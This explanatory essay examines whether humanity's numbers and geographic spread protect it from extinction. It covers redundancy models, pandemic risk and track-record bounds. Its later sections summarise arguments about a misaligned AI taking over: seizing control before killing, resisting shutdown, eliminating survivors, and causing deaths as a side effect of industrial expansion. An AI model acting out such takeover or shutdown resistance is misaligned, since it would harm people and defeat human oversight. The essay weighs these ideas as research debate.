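# Does human population size and geographic spread protect against extinction from engineered or agentic threats?

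## The dispersal argument and its terms

The dispersal argument is the claim that humanity's numbers and geographic spread make its extinction very unlikely. It comes up in discussions of human extinction from asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Its support comes partly from ecology, where biologists compare the fates of widespread and confined species, and partly from arithmetic, since a catastrophe can kill an enormous share of 8 billion people and still leave many alive.

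The palaeontologist Nick Longrich made the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?*. He wrote that humans have the largest geographic range of any mammal, so if one habitat is destroyed they still have others, and that they are so abundant that a pandemic or nuclear war that killed 99% of them would leave millions to rebuild. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, reported in Scientific American that a RAND team started its study of AI and extinction with the hypothesis that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed across the planet" for AI to wipe out.

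Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans are very numerous.
2. They live almost everywhere on land, in very different surroundings.
3. Any threat strikes places unequally, so some places escape or suffer lightly.
4. A small remnant can recover.
5. Therefore human extinction is very unlikely.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans are numerous and widely spread. The dispersal argument also depends on the claims that a catastrophe would harm some populations less than others and that the survivors would recover. Population data can't settle either claim, because both depend on what the threat is. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) examines what extinction would require. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.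 It would also have to overcome humanity's ability to learn about the danger and respond.

That last requirement concerns adaptability, which is a separate defence. Longrich puts more weight on it than on numbers or range, since people can change their behaviour in minutes, while other animals need generations to change their genes. Someone could reject the dispersal argument and still expect humans to survive by adapting. Longrich also lists weaknesses that a large population does not remove: humans are big, warm-blooded animals that need a constant supply of plentiful food, they reproduce slowly, and trade and travel connect their communities.

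### Extinction, collapse and kinds of threat

Extinction means the death of every human, or a fall to so few that the species dies out. Under the Red List rules of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN 2012), a species is extinct only when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Forty survivors, all too old to have children, would not meet that test, but the species would have no future, so the definition here needs its second condition. IUCN accounts for such cases by counting only mature individuals, those capable of reproduction, when it measures a population.

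Collapse is the breakdown of civilization, in which governments, trade and power supplies fail and perhaps most people die, but the species continues. Longrich thinks humans could live through this as scavengers, subsistence farmers or hunter-gatherers, and remarks that survival is a low bar. The dispersal argument is only that humanity would survive, even if billions of people died.

Much of the literature uses a broader term, existential risk, which covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Estimates of extinction risk and existential risk are easily confused. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers on how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something just as bad. Depending on the question's wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% put the chance at 10% or higher. Dispersal is relevant only to extinction. A large population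 would not protect against an outcome such as permanent tyranny, which could be just as bad even if everyone survived.

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a stated chance of surviving for a stated time. The term is inexact without both the chance and the time, since any population might die out eventually. The glossary in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *USFWS Species Status Assessment Framework* (2016) omits both, but it lists what a small population has to withstand. The list includes natural disasters and fluctuations in weather, disease and predators. It also includes chance differences in who survives and has children, which matter mainly when numbers are already low. Small populations also lose genetic diversity by chance, and harmful inherited traits then appear more often.

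A refuge is a place prepared, or naturally suited, to keep a group of people alive through a global catastrophe. A reservoir is another species, or a part of the environment, in which a pathogen can persist without the threatened host. Reservoirs matter because a pathogen that lives only in humans runs short of hosts as humans die.

A natural threat, such as an asteroid, a volcanic eruption or an ordinary disease, has properties that nobody designed. An engineered threat has properties that people or machines designed, but it does not adjust to its victims once it exists. The usual example is a modified pathogen, which may keep evolving, but natural selection has no goal and favours whatever spreads. An agentic threat is a person, group, state or AI system that pursues a goal and adjusts its actions to what its victims do. A state at war, for example, adjusts constantly to its enemy, but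 its goal is rarely to kill the whole species, and any climate change its weapons caused would not adjust to anyone.

These categories cut across the more common division between natural and human-caused dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh separates exogenous threats, which are broadly unrelated to human activity, from threats that human activity causes or closely shapes. Climate change is in the second group, although nobody designed it. ÓhÉigeartaigh also puts natural pandemics there because contact between people contributes so much to their spread.

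### How many people there are, and where

The world passed 8 billion people in 2023 and was due to reach 8.2 billion in July 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). The United Nations projected 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). Some disagreement is expected because statisticians have to correct most countries' data for errors. The Census Bureau projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, while the UN projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reported.

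Humans are unevenly distributed but live almost everywhere. China alone had 1.4 billion people in 2024, about one in six of everyone alive, while Longrich points to people on every continent and on remote oceanic islands, in desert, tundra and rainforest. IUCN measures a species' range in two ways. The extent of occurrence is the area inside the shortest boundary around all the places where the species lives, and the area of occupancy is the area it occupies within that boundary. For humans, the extent of occurrence is most of the globe. The area of occupancy is smaller, and it shrinks further on a finer map grid, which excludes more of the empty land.

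The most isolated peoples know that outsiders exist but avoid contact and choose to have no permanent relationship with them. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by the campaigning organisation Survival International, counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in 10 countries. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) places 188 of them in South America, including 124 in Brazil, six in Asia and two in the Pacific. Some groups are very small. An estimated 500 Hongana Manyawa live without outside contact in the forest on the Indonesian island of Halmahera.

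The figure of 196 is rough because countries count differently. Brazil lists each group separately, even where several probably belong to one people, while Peru counts the Mashco Piro once, although they live in separate groups across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Counting every group separately would give a higher total. These communities matter to the dispersal argument because they feed and house themselves without the outside world, so they would not necessarily starve if it collapsed. But they make up a tiny share of the world's population, and 95% of the groups live in the Amazon, so they are less scattered than the number 196 suggests. Isolation does not make them safe, either. Survival International warns that loggers, miners and others who invade their land could wipe out almost half of the groups within ten years.

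### The survivor arithmetic

A catastrophe that killed 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million, roughly the population of a large European country. One that killed 99.99% would leave 820,000. To reduce humanity to 5,000, a catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994% of people, or all but one in every 1.64 million. The 5,000 is a round number used for illustration, as published estimates of the minimum viable population differ.

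Much of the argument's appeal comes from how close 99.99994% is to everyone, but that figure doesn't measure how hard it is to kill that many people. If a threat weakens as it spreads, or runs out of victims within reach, each step closer to 100% is harder than the one before, and 99.99994% may be impossible. If instead the planet can no longer feed anyone, the last fraction of a percent dies for the same reason as the rest, and killing them takes no extra effort.

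It also matters where the survivors are. If 820,000 survivors were spread across today's settlements in proportion to population, a town of 10,000 would have one. If there were only 5,000 survivors, a city of ten million would have about six. People scattered that thinly might never meet, let alone raise children together. If the same 820,000 lived on a few islands that escaped harm altogether, they would be whole societies, with farmers and midwives among them. The argument therefore depends on unequal harm both to leave survivors and to leave them in groups that could recover.

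### Independent failure and common cause

To estimate how much protection dispersal gives, suppose that the world is divided into n regions and that a threat kills everyone in any given region with probability p. If the regions fail independently, meaning that the loss of one makes the loss of the others no more likely, the probability that all of them fail is pⁿ.

Engineers rely on this rule. The website Farnam Street quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor in which a car has two separate brake circuits, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance that both fail is one in a hundred, and adding a third circuit lowers the chance of total failure to one in a thousand. With 20 regions and p = 0.5, the chance of losing all of them is about one in a million.

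Now add a common cause, a single event or condition that can destroy all the populations together, however far apart they are. Let c be its probability. Either it happens, and everyone dies, or it does not happen, with probability 1 − c, and the regions take their separate chances as before. The total probability of extinction is therefore

c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With c at 1%, the figure for 20 regions goes from about one in a million to about one in a hundred, some ten thousand times higher. Adding regions does almost nothing to bring it down again:

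| Regions (p = 0.5) | All fail independently | With a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1.10% |
| 20 | about 1 in 1 million | 1.00% |
| 40 | about 1 in 1 trillion | 1.00% |

With seven or more regions, the common cause is a greater danger than independent failure. Doubling the regions from 20 to 40 makes independent failure of them all a million times less likely but barely changes the total risk, whereas halving c would cut the total nearly in half. An estimate of humanity's safety therefore depends more on what could reach every region than on how many regions there are.

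Dispersal also protects less when p, the probability that a threat empties a given region, is high. If p is 0.9, all 20 regions fail about 12% of the time, even if their failures are independent. Reducing that to about one in a billion would take roughly 200 regions.

Extending the independence assumption to individuals produces an absurd result. If each of 8.2 billion people had a 99.99% chance of dying, independently of everyone else, the probability that nobody survived would begin with more than 350,000 zeros after the decimal point. That number is not reassuring, because it depends entirely on the assumption. People in a catastrophe do not die independently, since they breathe the same air and eat from the same harvests.

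These figures illustrate how the formula behaves and are not estimates. The world is not divided into 20 equal regions, and nobody has measured p or c for human extinction.

### Redundancy in conservation planning

Conservationists facing the same problem with other species call the remedy redundancy. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service defines it as a species' ability to withstand catastrophic events, and describes it as "spreading risk among multiple populations". It is one of three principles the Service uses to judge a species' prospects. The second, resiliency, is the ability to withstand ordinary fluctuations, which depends mostly on the size and growth of each population. The third, representation, is the ability to adapt to long-term change, which depends on genetic and ecological variety.

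*Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* credits the principles to the biologists Shaffer and Stein. It explains that keeping several populations is useful because a disease outbreak or a change in climate may not affect all of them equally. The dispersal argument relies on the same claim about unequal harm, which the paper states only as a possibility. The paper also warns that the benefit is hard to quantify because most models that forecast a population's survival underestimate the effects of rare events. Human extinction would be such an event.

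Variety among the populations helps too. Covering the whole range of a species lowers the risk that similar conditions hit every population at once, according to *Representing connectivity*, a study of how to assess habitat. Designers call this diverse redundancy. An extract from *Universal Principles of Design* on O'Reilly gives the example of presenting the same information as text, audio and video, so that no single cause of failure removes all three. Humans have some of this variety because they live in tundra, desert and rainforest. But all 8 billion share one biology and one atmosphere, so some dangers could affect them all in the same way.

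*Spatially-Correlated Risk in Nature Reserve Site Selection* (Albers, Busby and colleagues, 2016) models a case between full independence and a common cause. In a landscape of 25 square parcels, a fire can start anywhere, or just outside, and burns the parcel where it starts along with every neighbouring one. The paper compares this with the same amount of burning scattered at random. In the random version, any two parcels burn together about 4% of the time. When fire spreads, two parcels side by side burn together in 6 of the 49 possible fires, or about 12%, and two parcels three steps apart in a row never do. (These percentages follow from the layout of the model.) Against a hazard that spreads a short way, then, distant parcels are less likely to be lost together than if their risks were independent, while adjacent parcels are more likely to be. This protection depends on how far a fire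 can travel, and no arrangement of reserves would help if one fire could cross the whole grid.

IUCN defines a "location" as an area in which a single threatening event can rapidly affect every individual of the species present. The size of a location therefore depends on how far the event reaches. The South African National Biodiversity Institute's *Glossary of Red List terms* notes that one location may include several subpopulations. The same species can have fifty locations for flooding but only one for a disease that reaches its whole range. IUCN treats a small number of locations as a sign that a species is vulnerable to rare but severe catastrophes.

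The n in the formula, the number of locations, therefore depends on the threat. It is in the thousands for an earthquake, but only one for the loss of the planet's breathable air. Most of the disagreement about the dispersal argument is about where engineered and agentic threats fall between those extremes, and there are three broad views. Some hold that humans are too many and too spread out for any plausible threat to reach and kill them all. Others hold that dispersal fails against a capable adversary that wants everyone dead, because it can respond to whatever keeps the survivors alive. A third group thinks protection depends on the kind of threat, so distance may be an excellent defence against one danger and worthless against another.

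## The view that humans are too many and too spread out to be wiped out

People who think humans are very hard to wipe out give different reasons. Longrich, the palaeontologist, points to the traits that help species survive catastrophes. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points to the immune system. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that those who warn of extinction haven't made their case. All of them can also point out that humans have already survived for at least 200,000 years.

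### A widespread animal with a varied diet

Longrich points to diet as well as range, numbers and quick cultural adaptation. An animal that depends on one food is in trouble when that food disappears, whereas people can live on many kinds of plants and animals. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) likewise lists a large range, a large population and a generalist diet as traits that lower a mammal's risk of extinction. Some of the weaknesses Longrich concedes, such as large bodies, are sometimes associated with a higher risk.

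A varied diet helps less when most foods fail together, as they could after a nuclear war if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests worldwide. In Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, François Diaz-Maurin of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says an all-out nuclear war could easily destroy humanity. But the article gives an estimated 360 million direct deaths in a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, followed by a famine that might kill more than five billion people in two years. Well over two billion people could still be alive, so someone who believes dispersal protects humanity can accept the forecast and still ask why the survivors would die too.

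Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, agrees in the same article that no single event is likely to kill everyone. He expects that extinction would come from several disasters in succession. If so, a threat can't be dismissed just because it would leave survivors, since they would face the next disaster with fewer people and fewer places to live.

### Immune variation

Adalja bases his argument on immunity and genetic diversity rather than distance. In a chapter of a book that he has posted online, *The Ultimate Resource*, he writes that the immune system, viewed across the whole species, can respond to almost any enemy imaginable. People also differ genetically, and some resist HIV or malaria. He concludes that these two facts almost ensure that any outbreak would leave "a substantial proportion of the population alive to rebuild".

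Isolation saves people whom a pathogen never reaches. Immune variation can save some of those it does reach, and a larger population contains more rare variants. A disease could therefore kill everyone only if it reached every settlement and nobody could resist it.

*Chapter 1* of the book lists what a pathogen would have to overcome to wipe out humanity. It would have to spread efficiently enough from person to person to cause a pandemic, which most microbes cannot do. It would then have to defeat the immune system and the vaccines, drugs and other tools that people develop against it. Adalja considers human ingenuity even stronger protection than immunity, and notes that COVID-19 vaccines were in use in less than a year. He agrees with most experts that disease could not cause human extinction, and thinks attention to the idea often distracts from practical public health. The only mammal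 that disease may have wiped out, the Christmas Island rat, was confined to its island and had no medicine.

Past epidemics partly support Adalja. The Black Death, for example, killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population. But Adalja credits the immune system's power to a long evolution among microbes, and that history is weaker evidence about a pathogen unlike those microbes. Resistance to HIV doesn't protect against malaria, so his conclusion requires enough variation for some people to resist each possible disease. He gives good reasons to expect this but doesn't prove it, as he concedes with the word "almost". The size of the resistant group also matters. If one person in a million resisted a disease that reached everyone else, about 8,200 people would survive, scattered across the world.

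### What 200,000 years of survival imply

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to set an upper bound on the extinction risk from all natural causes combined. They asked how high the yearly risk could have been, given how long humans have survived, because adding up the dangers from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards would miss any that nobody has thought of.

Suppose that the risk is constant, at a rate of μ per year. The probability of surviving for t years is then

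P = e^(−μt)

If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, humans would have had about a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Rates higher than that would make human survival an extraordinary fluke. The paper therefore treats 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper limit on the yearly risk and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one. Starting the clock earlier makes the limits tighter:

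| Starting point | Years survived | Likely limit on yearly risk | Nearly certain limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A one-in-ten chance of surviving at a given extinction rate does not mean there is a one-in-ten chance that the rate is that high. Calculating the second probability also requires an estimate of how likely each rate was to begin with. The limits for *Homo* are the most reassuring but also the least reliable, because the genus survived while every species in it except ours died out.

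The best-known objection is observer selection, the fact that only a species that has survived can study its own past. If developing science always took 200,000 years, every species that dated its own fossils would find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world had been. The long record might then reflect luck instead of safety.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a second random event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own history. If that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the limits barely change. Even when it arose extremely slowly in the model, the likely limit rose only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, and the nearly certain limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

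In a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science do so unusually early, before something kills them. Suppose that species typically go extinct after 1,000 years and typically need a million years to develop science. Those that did develop it would then usually have existed for about 1,000 years. Humans have existed for 200,000 years, which would be unlikely in such a dangerous world.

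The objection succeeds if science can't develop early. In a model where it takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, the record gives almost no information about the risk. The paper argues that this is implausible because chance plays a part in almost all biological and cultural change. It also cites archaeological evidence that symbolic art and other signs of modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, development did not follow a fixed timetable.

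Evidence from other species supports the same conclusion, and it is less open to the objection because human science didn't depend on their survival. The highest fossil estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species, which is well within both limits based on 200,000 years.

This reply is convincing for natural hazards, but it gives the dispersal argument less support than it might seem to. For most of those 200,000 years, humans were far fewer than today and lived in a smaller part of the world. Their survival shows that humans could withstand natural hazards without 8 billion people spread across every continent, but it can't show that numbers and range saved them. The paper keeps its estimate cautious by leaving out modern population and range as a possible extra margin of safety.

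### Whether past pandemics are a guide

The calculation covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite 2018 work by David Manheim, who argued that pandemics may not meet that condition. He argued that the probability of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than it appears from history, partly because of selection bias in the historical data and partly because the risk changes over time.

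Modern travel means that a disease that would once have killed one isolated group and then died out can now cross the world. Small groups that rarely met were close to being independent populations. Today's population is much larger and covers more territory, but it is also far more connected, so it has lost some of the separation that made geographic spread protective.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept the point and calculate that, for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 if the tightest limit on that risk is right. Other changes have made people safer. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, notes that public health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced COVID-19 cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020. Manheim's objection is a good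 reason to distrust very precise or confident figures for natural pandemics, but not to think that the risk is high.

### New threats and the burden of proof

The track-record argument is weaker against threats that people design or that pursue a goal. Early humans faced eruptions and epidemics, but nothing that set out to kill the whole species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their limits are not guaranteed to hold for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

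The same formula establishes little when the record is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and surviving those years rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 3%, by the one-in-ten standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural hazards. The formula can't be applied to a technology that doesn't exist yet, because there is no record.

Toby Ord, one of the paper's authors, believes that most of the danger comes from such technologies. In his book *The Precipice*, he put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. For extinction alone, the median estimates in an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference were 0.05% from natural pandemics and 2% from engineered ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use the survey in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) but warn that its answers were probably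 subjective and unreliable.

Thorstad searched Ord's chapter for an argument that would support the 1 in 30 estimate. He found accounts of laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons programme, the spread of biotechnology and a violent cult. In his view, these show that disease can do great harm and that a few people might want a catastrophe, but not that anyone could cause human extinction. Even 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that ranks engineered pandemics among the largest existential risks, expresses some uncertainty. Its *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* suggests that advanced biotechnology could cause pandemics that kill more than half of the population, but grants that there is "reasonable debate" about extinction.

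In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *David Thorstad*, Thorstad says that humans, like most species, are "very hard to kill", and that anyone who expects a pandemic to wipe them out has to explain how it would overcome their numbers, their dispersal and their ability to make vaccines. He argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so the burden of proof lies with whoever says that a new threat can reach everyone. RAND's researchers started from much the same presumption about AI.

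Thorstad's post said that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic would include an existential catastrophe. Readers raised two good objections to the post. One was that the comparison should be with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19. The other was that nobody can have empirical evidence about the biotechnology of 2085, and if only past data counted, no one could establish a new danger before it struck.

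Thorstad says in the interview that unlikely things do happen, but people are bad at telling a true warning from the many false ones. He recalls earlier predictions that self-replicating nanotechnology would destroy humanity. A statistical effect called the optimizer's curse supports his skepticism about such warnings. When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, the highest are often high partly because of error, and the least certain estimates can have the largest errors. titotal (2026) applies this to existential risk in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, but cautions that the post is not a rigorous scientific article. The effect is a reason to lower the top estimates, but the size of the reduction depends on how large the errors are, which is itself a guess for unprecedented threats.

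Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle. Thorstad says that when he asks for a detailed argument about engineered pandemics, people reply that publishing it would be dangerous. Withholding the details may be responsible, but it also shields weak arguments from criticism.

Placing the burden of proof on one side determines who has to produce an argument, but their failure to produce one doesn't make the probability of extinction low. To conclude that it is low, Thorstad also needs the premise that extinction was implausible to begin with, and he admits that this mostly depends on people's starting assumptions. Pressed for a figure in an earlier interview, he chose one a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's total of 1 in 6 for all existential risks this century. That would be around 1 in 600, which is low but higher than the likely upper limit on natural extinction risk, about 1 in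 870 per century.

### What would change their minds

Longrich's version of this view would look much weaker if disease wiped out an abundant mammal that lived across a whole continent, rather than a rat on one island. Adalja would have to reconsider if there were good evidence that one pathogen could overcome every obstacle on his list, including the tools people would invent while it spread.

Humanity's track record of survival includes close calls with disaster. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the upper limit they are nearly certain applies to the annual risk from natural causes. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but anyone who accepts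 it can't treat 200,000 years of survival as reassurance about nuclear weapons.

Thorstad asks for detailed arguments in academic journals. He began to answer the claim that AI systems would tend to seek power once researchers had published formal papers on it. More proof that some people want to destroy humanity would not persuade him, because he doubts that they are able to more than he doubts that they want to. He has asked why people with arguments too dangerous to publish don't take them to the CIA, where people with the right clearance could judge them, and he says he got no reply.

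## The view that dispersal fails against a capable adversary

Many people who fear that AI will end humanity agree that humans would be hard to wipe out by accident. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, says that even a global nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, but argues that an AI that took over the world would be different. An opponent with a goal can see who survived and act again, whereas a nuclear war stops whether or not anyone is left.

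The adversary in this view is usually a superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed machine intelligence among the technologies that could decide whether humanity has a future. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, he argued that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources, which would certainly include human bodies, and to remove potential threats, which might include humans.

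Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, extended this reasoning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The same year the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on these dangers, used a version of it against RAND's conclusion that AI would find it very hard to kill everyone. Put together, the case has four steps:

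1. The adversary would take control of human society first, which requires far fewer deaths than extinction.
2. Humans could not take control back.
3. The adversary would then have no deadline.
4. Isolated survivors would therefore be a problem it could return to, and no lasting limit on it.

If all four are true, the adversary could kill everyone, but it wouldn't necessarily want to. A separate argument is that it might kill people without wanting to, as a side effect of using the places where they live for something else.

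### Being able to and wanting to

MIRI's *The Problem* argues separately that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be motivated to wipe out humanity and that it would be able to. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky discusses only whether AI could defeat humanity, and thinks that anyone who accepts that it could should already be worried. But defeat does not imply extinction, since billions of people could survive it.

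In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count three outcomes as failing to survive: extinction; near-extinction, in which the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They describe four main ways humanity might survive: the science proves too hard, humanity bans the research, the AI's goals stop it from destroying people, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Population size and geographic spread are not on the list, partly because of how they define survival: a few thousand people left on remote islands would be a case of near-extinction. A defender of dispersal could accept this analysis and still expect the species to continue.

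An AI might bother with those islands because, as Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?*, survivors might build a rival superintelligence, and removing people looks easier than watching them forever. This is a good reason to remove engineers with computers, but it gives an AI little reason to remove an uncontacted people such as the Hongana Manyawa. According to AISafety.info, participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk likewise argued that an AI might leave remote populations alone as long as they didn't start to rebuild civilization.

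*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* goes further, arguing that even an AI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Its evidence is that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often reached arrangements short of catastrophe. This is a reason to doubt an AI would hunt people down, but being ignored is safe only if the AI's other activities leave people somewhere to live.

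### Control before killing

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The Observatory replied that this was the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The same share of today's world population would be roughly a million people. An AI might need even less force if it could persuade people not to resist or pay them to work for it. Once in control, the Observatory argued, it could cause extinction over any timespan it liked.

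A reader objected in the comments that losing control does not make it easier to kill every human with a given weapon, and that the Observatory had shifted its argument from extinction to conquest. The reply was that whoever controls a population can do what they like with it, including turning one part against another, and that past genocides show how easily this happens.

Taking control of governments first would work against most people and bring an adversary much closer to killing everyone. Governments have killed on an enormous scale once their victims could no longer resist or leave. But a government that surrenders can hand over only the people it governs in practice, and some communities have never answered to any government. Past genocides also left survivors, many of whom escaped abroad. The dispersal argument is mostly about whether the last fraction of a percent of people would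 survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite comparison, with chess, also gives more support to the claim that humanity would lose a conflict than to the claim that nobody would survive it. AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) explains that nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will play, but anyone can predict that it will beat a human. However, a chess program wins by trapping one king, often while many of the loser's pieces are still on the board.

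### Whether humans could take control back

The Dutch regained their country in 1945 because outside armies defeated Germany. An adversary that controlled the whole world would face no outside army. Human rulers also age and depend on other people to carry out their orders, but an AI with its own machines might have neither weakness. MIRI adds that a system pursuing almost any goal would treat attempts to shut it down or change that goal as obstacles, so it would prepare for them.

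In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) doubts that there would be a single winner. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents as well as billions of people, and many of them would want to stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those other agents on their side, and that the agents might make a deal with each other that excluded humans. Kraus thinks the agents' goals might not have to match ours perfectly to prevent that.

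If Kraus is right, control might never become permanent, and the argument from unlimited time would lose its main support. Survivors could still die in a struggle between rivals who have nothing against them.

### No deadline

Most catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes and epidemics, eventually end, and the dispersal argument assumes that some people will survive until conditions improve. If an adversary is in control, conditions may never improve. A comment defending the Observatory's post put the time available to such an adversary at billions of years.

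A small extension of the formula for independent failure illustrates why this matters. Suppose that n isolated communities remain and that the adversary has a probability q of destroying each one in any given year. The probability that all of them are gone after t years is

[1 − (1 − q)ᵗ]ⁿ

This is pⁿ again, except that p now rises towards 1 as time passes. With 20 communities and a yearly probability of only 1%, the results are:

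| Years | A given community is gone | All 20 are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | about 1 in 120 million |
| 100 | 63% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 300 | 95% | 37% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.9% |

Dispersal gives very strong protection over a century but almost none over a millennium. Adding more communities helps little. The chance that all of them are gone reaches 50% after about 336 years with 20 communities and after about 404 years with 40.

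In the model, survivors never found new communities. If they do, humanity may survive even if the adversary has unlimited time. Suppose each community founds others at an average rate b and the adversary destroys each one at a rate d. In the simplest model of this kind, if there are n communities at the start and b is larger than d, the probability that all communities eventually disappear is (d/b)ⁿ. For 20 communities that multiply twice as fast as the adversary destroys them, this probability is about one in a million, however long the attacks continue.

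So the adversary's lack of a deadline is decisive only if it can also stop survivors from spreading. The Observatory would presumably answer that control means being able to do this. But then the argument about time depends on the argument about control, and the adversary must control people in remote places as well as governments and cities. It must also stay motivated, since an AI that had no use for killing the last few thousand people in its first century might still have no reason to do so centuries later.

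### Death as a side effect

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says that if powerful AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". He and Yudkowsky compare this to what humans do to orangutans. Hardly anyone wants orangutans dead, but people clear their forests to use the land.

AISafety.info applies the argument to remote survivors. A superintelligence in control of the world could expand its industry much faster than humans have. It might cover the land with infrastructure, take the sunlight for power or heat the planet with its waste, and even the most remote islands would be affected. Dispersed groups would then share a common cause of death. The AI wouldn't have to look for anyone, and people who pose no threat to it would die along with those who do. This scenario is therefore a more serious challenge to the dispersal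 argument than an AI that hunts down survivors.

The usual objection is that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing people, because Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and that Arnault will not send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks such a small sacrifice is enough to make an AI spare people, but it leaves open how likely an AI is to have some small reason to spare them. Critics point out that people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on causes such as protecting nature.

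In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how likely human extinction would be if AIs with the wrong goals had already taken over. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. If the AIs had no motive to keep humans alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, either because the AIs cared slightly or because someone else with power would reward them for sparing people. Keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so a small motive could be enough. Allowing for cases where it isn't, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover, including 15 percentage points from industrial expansion. He expects about half of all people to die.

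The result depends heavily on that 85%. One reader of the notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Under Greenblatt's reasoning, that would make extinction much more likely than not.

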